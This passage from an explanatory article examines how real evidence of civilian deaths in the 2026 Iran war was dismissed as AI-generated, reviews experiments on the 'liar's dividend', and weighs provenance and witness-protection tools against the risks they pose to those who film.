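Iran's opponents have also dismissed real evidence as fake. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later the foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot report that later checks confirmed it was authentic. The doubt helped those who wanted to deny or play down the killing of children by American forces.

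The sceptics had seen actual fakes about Minab. Full Fact found that a widely shared picture of the burials was AI-generated and did not match the photographs released by Iranian state media. Alimardani told PolitiFact that the Iranian government had also "illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery", which helped people who denied the bombing.

Some accusers presented invented forensic evidence. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes the case of Erfan Kouchari, who photographed victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. An X user called his pictures "very likely all AI-generated" and posted coloured "heatmaps" of them as evidence. Two specialists said the heatmaps did not look like the output of real forensic tools, and one thought AI had made them. A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had recorded the same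 scene from another position seconds after Kouchari. Kouchari posted his unedited originals but wrote that he didn't expect them to change anyone's mind, and he later deleted the post.

About a week later, an account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute attacked a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. It used error level analysis, a real technique that looks for parts of an image that compress differently from the rest. But it analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons, so the results didn't apply to the original photograph. The thread got more than 600,000 views on X.

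### What experiments have measured

In several of these cases, somebody used a fake, or an invented claim of fakery, to dismiss something real. Nobody measured how many people believed these dismissals. Alimardani quotes one X user who replied to genuine footage of Iranian casualties that AI and manipulated headlines had "made me question everything", but one reply is weak evidence of how the wider audience reacted. Alimardani and Rigot also report that many Iranians doubted official reports of civilian deaths in June 2025. They attribute this largely to decades of government lies, which would have produced doubt even without AI.

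The main experiments on the liar's dividend are about politicians. Schiff and colleagues ran five with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a real story about a former politician's embarrassing remarks. They then saw either no response or an invented statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version of the statement stressed that nobody could tell what was true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

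The table shows how much each denial raised support for the politician, compared with silence, in the two experiments that used both text and video. The figures are in standard deviations.

| Denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what's true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

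In the 2021 text experiment, about 44% of people opposed the politician when he or she stayed silent, compared with 32–34% when the politician called the story misinformation. But the denials did not consistently reduce belief in the story, and they did not generally reduce trust in the media. Some participants may have wanted a reason to support the politician whether or not the story was true.

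A newer experiment suggests that video no longer offers much protection against false claims of fakery. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a real clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, they rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, against 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more likely to think the clip was manipulated.

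The study had no group in which the politician stayed silent, so it cannot separate how much lying helped the politician from how much admitting to being drunk at work hurt. The belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). Most participants were students, and the researchers collected the data in early 2024, when AI video was much worse than it is now.

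These scandals are very different from a massacre, and neither study tested the central claim about Iran, that seeing one exposed fake makes people doubt a different, genuine recording. Researchers could test it by showing some people the debunked street picture, then showing everyone the authentic Kahrizak footage, with an official denial for only some of them. There is good evidence that officials and activists exploit fakes, but little on how much difference this makes.

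### Making real footage harder to dismiss

WITNESS's researchers want cameras and editing software to attach to each file a record of its origin and edits. anlen and Alimardani suggest that photo agencies could start by requiring these records, known as content credentials. A reliable recording date would have exposed PRISONBREAK's recycled chanting videos immediately, but it would not have shown whether a caption was true. Footage without a record could also become easier to dismiss, even if the witness had left the record out for safety.

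That is a serious concern in Iran, where the data that authenticate a video could also lead the police to the person who filmed it. People who are identified can face severe punishment. In November 2026 rights groups reported that the Supreme Court had confirmed a death sentence for Sevda Ebrahimi, a 32-year-old video blogger. The accusations included sending media outlets abroad a photograph, taken from a distance, of a missile-impact site, according to The Korea Times' *Iranian woman blogger sentenced to death after sharing photo* (2026). The article does not explain how the authorities connected the picture to Ebrahimi and gives no reason to think a provenance record was involved.

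Alimardani and Rigot therefore favour tools such as Proofmode and Tella, which let witnesses control identifying data. They also favour messaging apps that can work during a shutdown and archives that keep copies in several places. These help only if the recording leaves the phone safely. Guards at checkpoints search phones, and an app for collecting evidence might arouse suspicion.

Having several specialists check a recording protects against one person's mistake or an invented heatmap, but it is slow, and the experts can disagree, as they did over the Borhan Street video. They can also endanger a witness by publishing how they worked out where the camera was. Hiding a witness's face with AI, as Generative AI for Good does, protects the witness but gives sceptics another reason to call the testimony fake.

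In another experiment, though, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the benefit politicians gained from a false denial. In the case of the eight women, the most useful evidence was the names, arrest dates and prisons that rights groups had recorded, since no analysis of the retouched pictures could have established what had happened to the women. Much of that information has to come from relatives and former prisoners, whom the government can also target.
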